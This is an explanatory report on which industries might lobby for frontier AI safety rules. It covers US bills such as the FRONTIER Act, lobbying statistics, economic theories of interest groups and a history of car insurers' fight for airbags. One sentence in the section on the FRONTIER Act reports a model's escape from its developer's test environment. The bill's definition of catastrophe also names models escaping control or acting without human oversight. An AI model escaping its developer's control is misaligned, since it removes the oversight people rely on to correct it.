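# Which industries could lobby for AI safety regulation

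## The AI rules in dispute and who lobbies over them

A countervailing lobby is an organised business interest that pushes for rules on a more powerful industry or on its own competitors. US car insurers formed one. When the federal government dropped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts in 1981, the insurer State Farm sued to restore it. The carmakers' association opposed the suit, but State Farm won in the Supreme Court in 1983.

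The artificial intelligence (AI) industry is now rich and lobbies over the rules that govern it. Its leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are frontier developers, which train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the most expensive to build. A far larger group of companies are deployers, which use someone else's model in their own products or operations, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website.

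Governments regulate AI for many reasons, including privacy, copyright and the safety of children. Frontier AI oversight covers only the rules aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier AI: safety plans, outside audits, incident reports, and powers to halt or correct a model.

### What the rules would require

Lawmakers largely agree on what counts as a catastrophe. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same numbers. The bill counts only harm from a single incident in which a model helps someone build a weapon with information not publicly available, acts without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or escapes its developer's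 or user's control.

A safety plan, usually called a "frontier AI framework", is a public document in which a developer explains how it will judge whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if so. An outside audit lets an independent party check on the developer. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell a government office when something has gone wrong, for instance if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Emergency powers let an official suspend a model. Under liability, the developer chooses its own precautions but must compensate victims if a court holds it responsible for harm.

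The European Union already has binding rules of this type. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025 the developers of new models above that line have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Commission's code of practice on how to comply, but Meta refused. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, although a revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product.

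### The fight over state laws

The United States has no comparable federal statute, so states have acted first. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with its own law, which lawmakers then reworked. The replacement text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure by large frontier developers, and states an intent that developers take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Illinois has since adopted a law too.

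Much of the lobbying in Washington concerns whether laws like these should survive. Under full federal preemption, a national law overrides all state laws on the same matter, while "floor" preemption leaves stricter state laws in place. Many technology companies want full preemption because they would rather comply with one set of rules than with fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent body has produced a similar one.

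So far the companies have mostly lost. In 2025 their allies in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. The music industry and others campaigned against it, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. State legislatures have kept passing AI bills. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad one, but he signed it.

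In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's state. There was also resistance from the right, where the Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

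### The FRONTIER Act and what may replace it

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft in seven weeks and introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. The timing helped them because OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its most advanced models were involved in a serious cyber incident. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

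The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The thresholds and duties are these, following the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Who falls in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
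| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months | A public safety framework that it must follow; a yearly independent audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from models in internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a verification organisation that the government licenses |

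The yearly auditor checks whether a developer is following its own framework, while the licensed verifier has to judge whether the framework and the precautions behind it are good enough. The bill's test for the verifier is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with no numerical threshold. Read literally, the test could let a very useful model pass with a level of danger that would make a less useful one fail.

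Verifiers who find an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the order only after a new finding. The penalty for breaking such an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaching the ordinary duties. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That is hard to reconcile with a rival proposal from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order a shutdown or slowdown, as reported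 in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The bill's computing thresholds and liability rules matter to anyone deciding whether to lobby. The first tier depends on computing power alone. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation. Federal and participating state attorneys general could seek fines for breaches of the ordinary duties, and wilfully violating an emergency order would be a crime. The bill's summary describes no new right for injured people to sue, but ordinary negligence and product liability claims should remain available because the bill preserves generally applicable state laws.

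The July text preempted much less state law than the June draft. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, or incident reporting, which targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Rules for deployers, laws protecting minors and state purchasing rules would stand. The change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* quotes the group as having changed its view. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

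The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised outline that turns the preemption clause into a federal minimum, so states could keep or pass more protective laws. She has not yet released the full text. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a competing outline, the SAFE AI Act, the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as bipartisan, with Maloy as the Republican among the three.

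Both efforts are aimed at the next Congress. H.R. 9925 lapses on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats then take control of the House and will be able to choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. President Trump can still veto bills, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Companies have to decide whether a federal floor is worth having, since they would still face stricter rules in some states.

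### Who lobbies on AI

The fullest count of AI lobbyists in Washington comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched five years of federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022. The number of organisations paying for this lobbying more than tripled over the same period, to 1,024.

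Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. That gives 6,110 for 2025. Corporations and their trade groups account for 5,016 of the pairings, or 82%, while unions, universities and advocacy organisations share the remaining 1,094. The breakdown by industry uses the same method and covers corporate clients only:

| Industry of the client | Lobbyists | Clients | Examples |
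|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 1,448 | 200 | Microsoft, Intuit, Adobe |
| Media and entertainment | 434 | 54 | Meta, Google, News Corp, Netflix |
| Financial services | 382 | 58 | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Defence (overlaps with other groups) | 259 | 57 | Anduril, Palantir, L3Harris |

These categories can be misleading. Media includes Meta and Google as well as publishers that are in dispute with AI companies over copyright, and the largest client in financial services is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. Insurance is listed separately in the Public Citizen chart and ranks twelfth of eighteen named industries, which means it has at least 50 lobbyists but far fewer than software.

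The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest general business lobby, has the most lobbyists of any individual client, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Further down are the electric utilities' association (38), the Retail Industry Leaders Association (31), the drugmakers' association PhRMA (30), Walmart (28) and the American Hospital Association (28). All of these clients have some business reason to care about AI, but few sell it. No insurer or insurance association is in this top group, and neither is OpenAI or Anthropic.

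The main limitation of the figures is that they do not show what each client asked for. A hospital association that wants developers to pay for faulty software would look identical to one that wants no AI rules at all. The counts also do not measure effort. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on taxes counts as much as one who worked only on AI, and a chipmaker's lobbyists may have spent their time on export rules. The search also misses some lobbying. A company that reported working on "energy infrastructure" may have meant data centres, and federal disclosures do not cover lobbying in state capitals or spending by super PACs, the political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. This is plausible because corporate lobbyists greatly outnumber all others in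 their data, but a count cannot establish that the lobbying caused the inaction.

Endorsements of a particular bill are more informative because they reveal a position. On 28 July 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published *What They're Saying*, which quotes praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations: the Institute for Law & AI, Fathom, the Alliance for a Better Future, Secure AI Now, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Encode AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Canary Institute for AI Policy. They are research institutes, policy groups and advocates. The Carnegie quote is from one fellow, Anton Leicht.

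None of the nine is a trade association or represents insurers, banks, hospitals, retailers or publishers. Fathom and AVERI come closest to representing a commercial interest. Both promote independent checking of AI systems, and the bill would create paid work for licensed verifiers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". But both groups argue for such a market as policy organisations, not as representatives of an existing auditing trade.

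CCIA was missing from the list in the sponsor's press release, but this is weak evidence that it was silent, since the sponsor's office chose whom to quote and a trade group might have supported the bill in private. In a statement on the bill's introduction, TechNet, another technology group, which represents chief executives and senior managers, called for a federal framework on national security risks. The group described the June draft, which had the broader preemption of state laws, as "a constructive starting point".

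## When an industry gains by having another one regulated

Banks, insurers and retailers were missing from the FRONTIER Act's published endorsements, and economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether to expect such industries to speak up. Some think a powerful industry provokes organised opposition from the businesses around it, while others think most of those businesses will stay quiet even when they have a lot to gain.

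### Customers, suppliers and the trouble of organising

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the optimistic case in *American Capitalism* (1952), in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). He thought that where a few large firms shared a market, they had mostly stopped undercutting one another, and that customers and suppliers now held them in check, rather than the competitors economists of the time relied on. He called this countervailing power. Steelworkers formed a strong union because the steel companies were strong, and big retail chains forced down manufacturers' prices by threatening to buy elsewhere or make the goods themselves. Monopoly profits give a seller's customers a reason to organise and a reward for doing so, because organised customers can take some of those profits.

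Galbraith admitted exceptions to countervailing power, such as house builders, who were too small to bargain with the companies that sold them materials. Countervailing power also stops working when demand is strong, because a seller with plenty of buyers can ignore any one of them. An AI developer with more customers than it can serve would be in that position. Galbraith's examples are mostly about prices and wages, and a customer that bargains hard over price may never ask a legislature for a safety rule.

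*The Logic of Collective Action* (Mancur Olson, 1965) argues that firms with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. A law that helps an industry helps every firm in it, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each firm would rather let the others pay. Economists call such a benefit a collective good. According to Olson, one member of a group will still pay the whole cost C if its share of the gain is larger, that is, if F × V > C, where V is the group's total gain and F is the fraction that member receives. In a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate, the owner of a vast estate may pass this test, while a cottage owner almost certainly will not.

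The test favours small groups. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson gave the example of a group of identical members, where each gets a tenth of whatever it wins for the group if there are ten members, and a millionth if there are a million. The test also favours groups with one very large member, which may act alone while the small ones benefit for free. Even then, the group gets less lobbying than would be best for it, because the large member stops once its own share of any further gain no longer covers the extra cost.

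Olson used this to explain why business has so many lobbies. Most industries contain few firms. For example, 153 of the 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a large group, so the US Chamber of Commerce has as much trouble organising as any other large group. Large groups can still organise if they offer something that only members receive, which Olson called a selective incentive. American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product.

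In the dictionary entry, Olson listed Galbraith's countervailing power among the ideas that take collective action for granted. This is a little unfair, because Galbraith did write that countervailing power needs some minimum capacity to organise. But Galbraith treated failure to organise as the exception, while Olson expected it of every large group without selective incentives. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture affect which groups organise, as well as group size and economics, so Olson's test is best treated as a first filter.

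### What an industry asks the state to do

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the main source of the modern idea of regulatory capture, that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own profit. He listed four favours an industry may seek: cash subsidies, limits on new entrants, curbs on substitute products and help with fixing prices. Cash is often less attractive than it looks, because new firms would enter the industry and share it. Curbs on substitutes matter most here, because they involve one industry seeking rules for another. Butter producers, for example, wanted the state to suppress margarine.

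Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits in 48 American states in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These three factors account for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the claim that railways used the limits against a competitor, and suggests that they had less success where farmers opposed them. But states with poor roads also had a public-interest reason to keep heavy trucks off them.

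Capture is a weaker explanation of how regulation begins. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) includes an essay by the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory in the 1970s. Peltzman points out that industries often fight new rules and gain influence over them only later, as happened with the New Deal's labour laws.

Peltzman also describes a plan to open rail and road freight to more competition, which he worked on as a member of President Nixon's economic staff in 1970 and 1971. The trucking companies and their union lobbied against it. The railways and shippers stood to gain, but they did not lobby actively for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, killed the plan. He revived it as president in 1975, after inflation and the collapse of a major railway had made the old system expensive to keep, and all of it became law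 within about five years. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that the winners from a rule will campaign for it. It also suggests that a crisis can do more to change the law than lobbying by the winners.

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Gary Becker, 1983) treats politics as a contest of pressure between groups. The outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much influence extra pressure brings, how many people are in each group, and the policy's deadweight cost, the value a tax or subsidy destroys as it moves money from one group to another. A higher deadweight cost makes recipients push less hard and payers push harder. This puts wasteful policies at a disadvantage and favors policies that correct a market failure, even when every group is selfish. Becker's view is more hopeful than Stigler's, but it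 depends on the people who benefit from a good policy applying some pressure.

In *Do interest groups compete?*, Amy Ando tested part of Becker's theory using data on lobbying over additions to the US endangered species list. The groups responded to what they stood to gain or lose, but Ando did not find support for the idea that they also reacted to each other's pressure. If the same held for AI, a new lobby for safety rules would not necessarily lead AI companies to spend more on lobbying. However, far less money is at stake in disputes over species, so they are weak evidence about AI.

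### Allies with different motives

A firm that would profit from a rule can join forces with people who want it on principle. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named this idea after two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed legal shops and bars. When Yandle joined the government, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

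In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He added that the two groups want different details in the law. Bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales because it removes competitors, but they would not want a ban on Sunday drinking, which would reduce demand. A business that joins safety advocates in asking for an AI law may likewise want the version that most increases its profits, which could do little for safety.

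Competitors can also be bootleggers, supporting regulation because they profit from it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) studies a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. If the dominant firm cuts prices to hurt its rivals, it loses money too, and it gains only if they leave and it can raise prices later. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less, the market price rises and the dominant firm profits at once. A compulsory product standard can raise rivals' costs while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

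Salop and Scheffman's condition is that the price must rise by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. The price rise equals the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), divided by

1 + (elasticity of demand) ÷ (elasticity of rivals' supply × rivals' share of the market).

Elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to price. A demand elasticity of 0.5 means that a 10% price rise reduces sales by about 5%.

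In an invented example, a safety rule costs the dominant firm $1 per unit and its rivals $4. The rivals have 40% of the market and a supply elasticity of 1. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price rises by about $1.78 and the dominant firm gains 78 cents a unit. If customers leave much more readily, with an elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 67 cents and the dominant firm loses money on the rule. A large company can therefore profit from a rule that applies equally to everyone, even one that doesn't make the product safer, if its rivals find the rule harder to meet and customers have few alternatives.

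### When lobbying pays

Olson's test assumes that whoever pays the cost gets the benefit. Lobbying rarely guarantees a law, so the test needs one more term, the added chance that the rule passes. A firm should lobby when

its share of the sector's avoided loss × the added chance that the rule passes > the cost of lobbying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule on AI would save a sector $2 billion, and that a $5 million campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. The campaign is then worth 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, to the sector. A firm would need to make up at least 5% of the sector to justify paying for the campaign alone.

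| Firm | Value of the rule to the firm | Expected gain from the campaign | Pays $5 million alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 15% of the sector | $300 million | $15 million | Yes |
| Is one of 200 equal firms | $10 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Has 15%, but can shift 90% of its loss to others by contract | $30 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Has 15%, but can refuse the risky business and give up $4 million of profit | $4 million | $0.2 million | No |

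The 200 equal firms could still run the campaign together. Each would pay $25,000 for an expected gain of $500,000. But each would do better by letting the other 199 pay, so the campaign may never start unless a trade association already collects dues from them for other reasons.

The large firm's decision depends heavily on how hard AI companies lobby against regulation. If their opposition meant that the firm's lobbying raised the chance of regulation by only 1 percentage point instead of 5, the firm's expected gain would fall from $15 million to $3 million and it would not lobby.

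In the last two rows, the firm is as large as in the first and faces the same $300 million loss, but it can protect itself more cheaply. The value of a rule to a firm is the loss that would remain after the firm had protected itself as cheaply as it could. An insurer can write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, and a business customer can make its supplier promise to pay for any damage. Such steps do not need a vote in Congress, but they must be cheap. If refusing the risky business meant giving up $200 million of profit, the rule would again be worth $200 million, the expected gain would be $10 million, and lobbying would be profitable.

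The condition also gives firms more reason to lobby for rules against everyday harm than for rules against rare disasters. A disaster that would cost a firm $1 billion, with a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, has an expected cost of $1 million a year. Faulty software that costs the same firm $20 million every year is 20 times as expensive. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its shareholders have no financial reason to care about further damage once it is bankrupt.

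### Five questions about any industry

The theories and the arithmetic lead to five questions about any industry that might lobby for AI rules.

1. Does the industry lose from unsafe AI, or does it gain from a rule? A company that pays for accidents profits when there are fewer of them. A competitor, or a company that sells compliance services, can profit from a rule that prevents no accidents at all.

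2. Has it a cheaper way out than lobbying? If it can refuse the risk, pass it on by contract or change supplier, even a large industry may have little reason to ask for a law.

3. Is it concentrated, or has it a strong trade body? One firm with a large share may act alone. Many small firms need an association that they would join anyway.

4. Would the rule it wants reduce catastrophic risk? An industry may lobby hard and successfully for something other than frontier AI oversight, such as payment for copyrighted work.

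5. Has it money, access and independence from AI companies? Stigler wrote that an industry must pay for regulation with votes and resources, so employees in many congressional districts can be as useful as cash. Independence affects the cost side of the condition. A company that relies on an AI developer for a product or for revenue, or that owns shares in one, must add any damage to that relationship to its lobbying bill.

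## How car insurers came to lobby against carmakers

After a crash, car insurers pay to repair cars, treat the injured and settle claims against drivers at fault, and they cannot stop covering crashes without leaving the business. This gave them good reason to want safer cars, but for years they sided with the carmakers. After they changed their minds, it took another 22 years to get a law requiring airbags.

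*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) gives the most detailed account of the fight. Martin Albaum was an officer of a car insurer and served for 18 years on the board of the insurers' research institute, which supported his book. Although he had reason to flatter the insurers, he records that most of them joined late.

### Insurers on the carmakers' side

Until the 1960s, American road safety policy dealt with roads and drivers. Carmakers supported this approach for decades while making their cars bigger, more powerful and faster, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Police forces, driving teachers and the National Safety Council taught that drivers caused almost every accident.

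Insurers joined carmakers in promoting driver education and traffic laws over rules on vehicle design, according to the legal scholar Lindsay Wiley's *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior* (2014). In 1959, three insurance associations representing 80% of the US car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). At first the institute only supported other organisations' safety work, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

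The one exception was the insurer Liberty Mutual. Between 1951 and 1961 it paid its chief engineer, Frank Crandell, to design cars whose occupants could survive a crash at 40 to 50 miles per hour. His team built two prototypes, Survival Cars I and II, from ordinary production models. Carmakers ignored or mocked them, and insurers then stayed out of car design for a decade. Liberty Mutual had paid the whole cost of a project that would have reduced every insurer's claims, which is the problem Olson described. It also had no way to make carmakers use the designs.

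### The research that changed their minds

The case against car design came mostly from doctors and engineers. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why he had lived, ran a crash injury research project at Cornell's medical school. The project helped the Indiana State Police collect data on car crashes, and in 1952 it reported that most fatal rural crashes involved people thrown out of the car. Doors, steering assemblies and windshields killed most of those who died inside. DeHaven told car engineers that driving without belts or padding was like shipping fragile goods loose in a box.

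In 1955 the American College of Surgeons asked carmakers for stronger doors, padded interiors and seat belts. The American Medical Association went further and urged the president to seek a national body to regulate how cars were built.

William Haddon, a public health doctor in New York State, turned these findings into a general theory. He argued that people should study crash injuries as they studied diseases. The body is injured when it absorbs more energy than it can tolerate, and this happens in the "second collision", when the occupant hits the inside of the car. An engineer can make the second collision less harmful without knowing why the car crashed. Haddon preferred "passive" protection, which works without any effort from the person it protects, as chlorinated water does. Seat belts are "active" protection because people have to fasten them, and at the time most did not.

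Deaths on American roads rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. That year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the government to set safety standards for new cars. Albaum attributes the law to the medical and engineering research, a few members of Congress and Ralph Nader, the young lawyer who wrote *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors (GM) hired private detectives to investigate Nader, which helped the campaign for the law. Insurers were not prominent in that campaign, and Nader's book had criticised them for supporting the status quo.

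Haddon became the first head of the new safety agency, later named the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). He left in February 1969, when President Nixon's transportation secretary, John Volpe, asked him to resign. The insurers hired him that year as president of IIHS, and the institute began doing its own research. According to a later IIHS account, Thomas Morrill of State Farm welcomed Haddon by praising the value of "unbiased scientific data".

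The insurers had two reasons to change. Wiley emphasises the evidence that convinced them better cars would save more lives and money than better drivers. Albaum adds that premiums were rising quickly in the late 1960s, and that insurers began to see federal car standards as a way to slow the increase. They needed the government's help because their clients were drivers, so they had no contracts with carmakers that would let them influence car design. An insurer that covers a factory, by contrast, can inspect it and set conditions, an approach usually called regulation by insurance.

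IIHS also had data that others lacked. In 1972 it set up the Highway Loss Data Institute, which pools insurers' claims records and compares losses by make and model. The institute found early on that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although many people thought small cars were better at avoiding crashes.

### The airbag fight

The most important dispute was over passive restraints, devices that hold people in place during a crash without any action on their part. There were two main types, airbags and seat belts that fasten automatically. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in the history of the federal rule. The main decisions were these:

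| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes to require airbags or an equivalent by January 1972 |
| 1970 | It requires passive restraints in the front seats of new cars from July 1973 |
| 1971–72 | It moves the date to August 1975 and meanwhile accepts belts with an "ignition interlock", which stops the car from starting until people buckle up |
| 1974 | Congress bans interlock requirements because drivers hate them |
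| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends the passive restraint rule and proposes a trial with up to 500,000 cars |
| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams restores the rule, starting with large cars of model year 1982 |
| 1981 | Under Secretary Andrew Lewis, NHTSA withdraws it |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole restores it, with a phase-in from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in the front seats of all new cars by model year 1998 |

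Allstate was the only car insurer to comment on the 1970 proposal. It suggested requiring airbags for the front passenger seat in 1973 and for the other seats a year later. IIHS did not comment, although it had invited Volpe and the new head of NHTSA, Douglas Toms, to make their case at a symposium in June.

Allstate became the most vocal supporter of airbags outside the government and the consumer movement. It bought airbag-equipped cars from Ford and GM for its own fleet, added seat belts to the GM cars, and advertised airbags in magazines and on television. Allstate and some other insurers offered discounts on the part of the premium that covers medical costs. The discounts had little effect because there were few airbag cars to insure. GM sold only about 10,000 of them to the public between 1974 and 1976.

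On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, complained to President Nixon in the Oval Office about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon ordered him to have Volpe stop the airbag rules. Volpe protested in a handwritten letter, but Nixon would not change his mind. This led to the delay to 1975, with the interlock as a temporary alternative. According to a White House memo from the negotiations, the carmakers found the new date acceptable but planned to say publicly that they wanted a later one.

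The carmakers also went to court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could require technology that carmakers had not yet fully developed, but told NHTSA to write a more exact specification for its crash-test dummies. NHTSA adopted a new dummy in August 1973.

Insurers' technical knowledge mattered most in the argument over how well airbags worked. In 1973 GM published a study in which four of its engineers examined 706 fatal crashes and judged which victims airbags or seat belts would have saved. They estimated that airbags alone would have saved 18% of the victims, and that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31% if everyone had worn them. John Trees, an Allstate actuary, told a Senate committee that nobody had shown the method to be reliable. He also said that about half the cases came from a GM subsidiary that insured cars only against physical damage,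 so the sample had too many single-car crashes, which are more severe.

Trees was right about the sample, but GM's figure for airbags was close to NHTSA's later estimate that an airbag cuts an unbelted driver's risk of death by about 14%. The case for airbags depended on how few people wore belts. By GM's own figures, if one person in five had worn them, belts would have saved about 6% of the victims, a third as many as airbags.

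IIHS studied whether people could be persuaded to buckle up. It showed television messages about seat belts to half of 13,000 cable subscribers in one city, as often as a major advertising campaign would, and found no significant difference in belt use between the two halves. It also observed 5,600 new cars and found that 18% of drivers wore belts in cars with a warning buzzer and light, compared with 16% in cars without one. Both results weakened the case for the old policy of educating drivers. But IIHS also sponsored a study that helped the carmakers, which found that lap belts cut serious and fatal injuries by 43% when people wore them. Later in the 1970s, IIHS crash-tested airbags and showed film of the tests to a congressional committee.

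### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

When NHTSA restored the rule in 1977, it estimated that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and most of these belts were easy to detach and leave off. NHTSA, now under President Reagan, concluded that it could no longer count on much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion, and withdrew it.

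State Farm hired a large Washington law firm and sued. According to Nader's *Insurance Companies Want Safer Autos*, the National Association of Independent Insurers and three health organisations, including the American Public Health Association, joined the case. The following year, Nader wrote that many insurers wanted airbags in their company cars but could not find a carmaker willing to sell them any. He also praised the insurer United Services Automobile Association for publishing a comparison of death rates by car model, which annoyed the carmakers.

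State Farm only had to show that NHTSA had not justified its change of policy, not that the government had to require airbags. The Supreme Court agreed that it had not. White reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags, which it still believed were effective. NHTSA had not discussed that option in its statement. White also wrote that the car industry had fought "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost.

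All nine justices joined that part of the ruling. They split 5 to 4 on whether NHTSA had also been too quick to dismiss detachable belts. William Rehnquist argued in his partial dissent that a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently if it explains itself and stays within the law. The Supreme Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without requiring airbags, so the Reagan administration could have tried again to abandon the rule with better reasons.

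Dole instead restored it in July 1984, with a clause that would cancel it if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The Justice Department later described the rule as requiring passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in. State Farm also challenged the new rule, but an appeals court rejected its case in September 1986. Carmakers paid for a campaign for state belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few of these laws met Dole's conditions, so the requirement survived.

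Carmakers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts, and buyers preferred airbags. In 1988 Chrysler became the first American carmaker to make driver airbags standard equipment. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had lobbied Nixon against them 17 years earlier. Carmakers were already switching to airbags when Congress made them compulsory in 1991.

### How much was due to the insurers

The 1991 law came 39 years after the Indiana crash data and 22 years after the first federal proposal. Insurers were allied with carmakers or uninvolved for the first 17 of those 39 years. Wiley considers the insurers' role crucial, but several other groups can also claim credit for the law.

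Federal officials have the strongest claim to have started the push for an airbag rule. Haddon was promoting airbags at NHTSA in July 1968, before the insurers hired him, and Volpe approved the first proposal after seeing test films in 1969. Allstate's comment came a year later. Toms and Volpe defended the rule against the carmakers, and Volpe also defended it against his own president. But they could not protect it from changes in White House policy, which led to its delay in 1971 and withdrawal in 1981.

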